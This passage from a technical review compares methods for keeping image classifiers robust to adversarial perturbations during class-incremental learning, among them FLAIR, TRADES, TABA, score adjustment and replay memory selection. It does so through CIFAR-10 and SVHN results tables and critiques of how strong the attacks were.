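By this estimate, an attacker can make the network misclassify about two-thirds of the old-class images that it classifies correctly without an attack, but only a fifth to a third of such images from the newest classes.

The robust accuracy assumed for the newest task is probably too high, because earlier tasks had fewer competing classes when they were new, which raised their best accuracy. If the newest task's robust accuracy with 5,120 images were 50% instead of 61%, the surviving shares would be 54% for the newest task and 40% for the old ones, a smaller gap than in the original estimate.

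Some of the gap probably comes from the classes themselves, since ship and truck, the last task in the usual order, were also among the more robust classes in Tian and colleagues' jointly trained network. The estimate is therefore a reason to measure the gap directly, with different class orders.

Storing more images for replay doesn't always make a classifier much more robust. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that teaches the network to classify unaltered images correctly and penalises any difference between its predictions for an image and for the attacked version. In Mi and colleagues' tests, replay with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 15.72% with 200 stored images and 16.30% with 5,120. Cho and colleagues saw TRADES improve from 17.03% with 500 images to 22.99% with 2,000, so the small gain in Mi and colleagues' tests may be due to their training settings.

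### Naming the task helps

Robust accuracy is much higher in the task-incremental setting. Mi and colleagues report 44.30% for adversarially trained replay with 200 stored images and 56.59% with 5,120, compared with 74.63% for joint training.

In this setting, the old tasks must have kept real robustness. With 200 images, they average at least 30%, even if the newest task scores 100%. In the class-incremental setting, they could average at most 22%, even if the newest task scored zero.

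Robust accuracy improves when the network is given the task, partly because the network keeps much of the boundary between airplane and automobile, which it learned with all the data. It learned the boundary between airplane and ship with only a few stored airplanes. The attacker also has only one wrong class to target when the task is given, which helps the jointly trained network too. With 200 stored images, the network reaches 59% of the jointly trained network's robust accuracy when both are given the task and 35% when neither is.

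### Training that spares the old scores

Cho and colleagues designed FLAIR to prevent training on attacked new images from lowering the scores of old classes. When FLAIR trains on the labels of a new task, it uses only the outputs for the new classes and treats each one as a separate yes-or-no decision. Learning to classify an attacked ship correctly therefore doesn't directly lower the airplane score. A distillation term trains the network to give the same old-class outputs as the previous version did for the same attacked image. In ordinary distillation, one part of the loss pulls the old scores toward their previous values while another pushes them down.

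FLAIR also has a term, described below, that preserves the flatness of the loss. A variant, FLAIR+, adds stronger data augmentation, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and old classes have little.

The table below shows the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is robust accuracy just after the network learned each task, averaged over the five tasks. It is calculated from the two columns before it, as final robust accuracy minus four-fifths of robust backward transfer.

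| Method | Images in memory | Accuracy before attack (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Robust backward transfer | Robust accuracy when new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 18.98 | 16.30 | −72.36 | 74.2 |
| FLAIR | 0 | 43.64 | 18.42 | −22.09 | 36.1 |
| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.22 | 22.42 | −24.66 | 42.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 | −59.35 | 71.8 |
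| iCaRL with adversarial training | 2,000 | 57.78 | 27.29 | −13.51 | 38.1 |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.81 | 30.28 | −12.08 | 39.9 |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.29 | 33.35 | −12.49 | 43.3 |

FLAIR has the best or nearly the best result in every column except the last. With 2,000 stored images, it loses 12 points of robust accuracy on old tasks, while plain adversarial training loses 59. But FLAIR starts at about 40% robust accuracy on a new task, compared with 72% for plain adversarial training, and much of its improvement in backward transfer comes from this lower starting point. The trade-off is still worthwhile because the final average rises by six points, but FLAIR protects all tasks moderately and doesn't give old classes the protection that new ones normally get.

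Results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, show this most clearly. With 2,000 stored images, FLAIR lost almost no robustness on old tasks, with a backward transfer of −1.58. Its robust accuracy was about 32% when tasks were new and 31.11% at the end. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from about 68% to 22.54%.

The gains don't seem to depend on the choice of attack. With a memory of 2,000 images, FLAIR had 27.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 23.86% for plain adversarial training. Cho and colleagues also trained FLAIR four times without a memory, and its robust accuracy under PGD varied by less than one percentage point.

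Kwon and Kim tried to avoid the harmful attacks. They adversarially trained a separate network on the current task alone, used it to make attacked images, and added those images to the main network's training data. These attacks can't target old classes because the separate network wasn't trained on them. With 200 stored images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.39% with ordinary adversarial training to 20.08%, and accuracy on unattacked images rose from 45.52% to 50.16%.

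These robust accuracies are probably too high, because Kwon and Kim tested with only four steps of PGD. Their attack left an undefended replay network with 13.15% accuracy, while Mi and colleagues' 20-step attack reduced a similar network's accuracy to almost zero. The main network also never trains on attacks against itself, so a stronger attack might remove much of the gain.

### Adjusting scores and choosing what to store

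Mi and colleagues let the new task's images affect old scores, but they weaken the effect. During training, they subtract a constant vᵢ from the score of each class i before they compute the loss:

vᵢ = −log(nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ) − αᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training images of class i and αᵢ is an adjustable setting. Rare classes get a larger constant. If an old class has 25 images and a new one has 5,000, the first term alone makes the old class's constant larger by log 200, or about 5.3. For an attacked image of a ship, the constants greatly lower the probability of "airplane" used in the loss, so the update pushes the airplane score down less. For an attacked image of an airplane from the memory, they raise the probability of "ship", so the update pushes the ship score down more. Class-size corrections for long-tailed data use the same idea.

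Mi and colleagues also change which images the network stores. They run a ten-step attack on each training image and count the steps at which the network misclassifies it. They then fill the memory with images chosen at random from those misclassified at fewer than five steps. This excludes images close to a decision boundary, which the network might overfit, and is meant to reduce the distorted gradients that a small memory causes.

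The table shows the effect of both changes together on CIFAR-10, in percent, with forgetting of robust accuracy in points.

| Training | Images in memory | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy | Robustness forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 200 | 28.18 → 35.68 | 17.86 → 18.40 | 69.58 → 67.85 |
| Plain adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.88 → 64.34 | 27.28 → 31.31 | 41.66 → 20.46 |
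| TRADES | 200 | 22.42 → 43.34 | 15.72 → 19.85 | 64.95 → 30.78 |
| TRADES | 5,120 | 20.36 → 39.80 | 16.30 → 23.07 | 72.85 → 41.37 |

Robust accuracy improves in every case, by between half a point and just under seven points. As with FLAIR, the network forgets less partly because it learns new tasks less robustly. With plain adversarial training and 5,120 images, the earlier formulas suggest that the changes lower robust accuracy on the newest task from 61% to 48% and raise it on the old tasks from 19% to 27%. After the changes, 57% of correct answers on the newest task survive an attack, compared with 46% on the old tasks. By this estimate, the method closes roughly two-thirds of the gap between these survival rates.

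The adjusted scores account for most of the benefit. With TRADES and 200 images, they raised robust accuracy from 15.72% to 18.58%. Adding the memory selection raised it to 19.81%, but results varied by nearly two points between runs. In Mi and colleagues' supplementary tests, memory selection alone raised robust accuracy from 51.33% to 59.50% in the task-incremental setting, but it didn't help in the class-incremental setting, where robust accuracy was 15.50%. Choosing old images better therefore seems to strengthen the boundaries within old tasks, but it can't offset the pressure from new classes.

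The supplement also reports an attack adapted to the method, which uses the adjusted scores when it alters the images. With TRADES and 200 stored images, the network kept 41.76% accuracy under the adapted AutoAttack and 18.35% under the standard one. A proper adaptive attack should be at least as strong as the standard one, so the lower figure is the better estimate of robustness. Under RayS, an attack that needs only the model's predicted classes, replay with TRADES kept 7.55% accuracy, about half its accuracy under AutoAttack. If the two tests used the same images and budget, the AutoAttack figure overstates that network's robustness.

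Most of these networks are ResNets, but Mi and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 200 stored images, ordinary replay with adversarial training gave the transformer a robust accuracy of 18.05%, almost the same as the ResNet's. Their changes raised the transformer's accuracy to 30.42% but the ResNet's by only half a percentage point. They don't say whether they pretrained the transformer, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining would protect old classes.

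### Should the memory hold images near the boundary?

An earlier method takes the opposite approach to storing only images that are hard to attack. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, argue that images near a decision boundary contribute most to robustness. Their method, TABA, collects old and new images that the network misclassified under attack in the previous pass through the data. It then blends an old image x_old with a new one x_new, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

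x = λ·x_old + (1 − λ)·x_new, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55

The blended images lie between old and new classes, where the replay memory provides the least information.

Bai and colleagues added TABA to an adversarially trained version of iCaRL that stored 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose from 36.83% to 38.41% under PGD and from 16.71% to 19.74% under AutoAttack. The large difference between the attacks suggests that their seven-step PGD was too weak for these networks. Simply storing some boundary images hardly changed accuracy under PGD but lowered it to 10.88% under AutoAttack.

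Cho and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of blending. Their adversarially trained iCaRL reached 25.87% accuracy under AutoAttack without TABA and 18.45% with TABA at λ = 0.5. TABA worked best at λ = 0, which removes the old image from the blend. Bai and colleagues had not published their code, so the two versions of TABA may differ. Still, the evidence that boundary images protect old classes is weak, and storing them may do harm.

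### Does a flat loss keep old classes robust?

Adversarial training usually makes the loss flat around each training image, meaning that small changes to the image change the loss only slightly. Cho and colleagues propose that old classes lose their robustness because later training destroys this flatness. They measure the change with "gradient forgetting":

GF = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σᵢ average of ‖∇f_T(x) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖, for i = 1 to T − 1

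Here fᵢ is the network just after training on task i, f_T is the final network, x is a test image from task i, and the gradients are with respect to x. A similar measure, Hessian forgetting, compares the second derivatives, which describe curvature.

Computing these derivatives during training would be expensive, so FLAIR uses a shortcut. For a small change δ, the change in a network's output is approximately

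f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. FLAIR trains the new network to reproduce the previous network's output *difference* between an image and its attacked version, which indirectly preserves both the slope and the curvature in the direction of the attack.

On CIFAR-10 without a replay memory, gradient forgetting was 1.64 for plain adversarial training, 0.96 for FLAIR without this term and 0.58 with it. Adding the term had a smaller effect on robustness, raising robust accuracy from 16.60% to 18.42% and improving robust backward transfer from −28.41 to −22.09.

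Gradient forgetting also measures how much the gradient changed, not how steep the loss became. If a gradient turned but kept its length, the score would be high even though the loss was no steeper. The results therefore support preserving the old network's response to attacks, but they don't show that the loss ends up steeper around old classes than around new ones.

In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) preserve the same gradients by restricting weight updates, without storing old images. After each task, they find the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary and the main directions in which those inputs respond to changes in the image. Later updates to most layers can move the weights only at right angles to both sets of directions. This keeps the network's outputs for old images, and the gradients of those outputs, nearly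 constant.

To measure what protecting the gradients adds, Ru and colleagues compared it with gradient projection memory, an existing method that protects only the outputs. They combined each method with a defence that penalises large gradients. On ten tasks of permuted MNIST, protecting the gradients raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, that accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 36.6%, and accuracy on unattacked images fell from 53.7% to 48.0%. Each restriction leaves the model less freedom to learn new classes.

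The CIFAR-100 test was also fairly easy. Each task had its own first layer and classifier, so the network had to be told which task each image came from, and the AutoAttack budget was only 2/255. Ru and colleagues explain that at typical budgets, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness on a task after training on two or three more. Their results for the one-step attack on CIFAR-100 look wrong, because the network's accuracy is higher under attack (67.2%) than without one (48.0%).

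### Robust accuracy task by task

In *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) report robust accuracy for each task, while the other studies mostly average it across tasks. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks in random class order and stored 100 images per class. For each new task, they used the stored images to search a large public collection for similar unlabeled images. They then trained the new network to match the old network's responses to these unlabeled images.

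The table below shows percent accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, measured after the last task. All networks were trained on attacked images. "Plain distillation" trains the new network to match the old network's outputs on unaltered images only. "Robust distillation" trains it to match those outputs even when it is given an attacked version of the image, and adds a TRADES penalty. The last row combines two classifiers, one trained on equal numbers of images per class and the other on randomly drawn images.

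| Method | Task 1 (oldest) | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 (newest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 54.00 | 58.70 | 39.60 | 28.30 | 21.35 | 40.39 |
| Plain distillation | 4.10 | 14.30 | 6.35 | 5.10 | 24.20 | 10.81 |
| Robust distillation | 37.00 | 30.00 | 30.60 | 16.60 | 5.10 | 23.86 |
| Robust distillation, two classifiers | 48.15 | 50.85 | 39.40 | 19.60 | 42.75 | 40.15 |

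The joint network learned all the tasks together, yet it is more than twice as robust on the first task as on the last, so the last two classes must be hard to defend. The raw figures in the bottom row can therefore mislead. The oldest task looks better protected than the newest, at 48.15% against 42.75%. Compared with the joint network, however, the oldest task is about 6 points lower and the newest is 21 points higher.

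With plain distillation, the old tasks keep between 8% and 24% of the joint network's robust accuracy and the newest task slightly exceeds it, as expected if adversarial training protects mainly new classes. With robust distillation the pattern reverses, and the four old tasks keep between 51% and 77% while the newest keeps only 24%. That result comes from a classifier trained on balanced batches, which favour old classes compared with ordinary training. Adding the second classifier, which does better on new classes, raised the newest task from 5.10% to 42.75% and also improved the old tasks.

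So the gap in robust accuracy between old and new classes depends on how training balances them, and it can even reverse. Storing more images also raised robust accuracy. In another version of the method, the average rose from 17.30% with 10 images per class to 24.67% with 100, with gains on all five tasks.

The bottom row's average is within a quarter of a point of joint training's, but the comparison favors the method. The continual learner had up to 5,000 extra unlabeled images per class, and the joint network's 40.39% is about ten points below that of the joint network in Mi and colleagues' study. Most of the extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 and whose images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. The scores for each task also don't separate ordinary errors from successful attacks.
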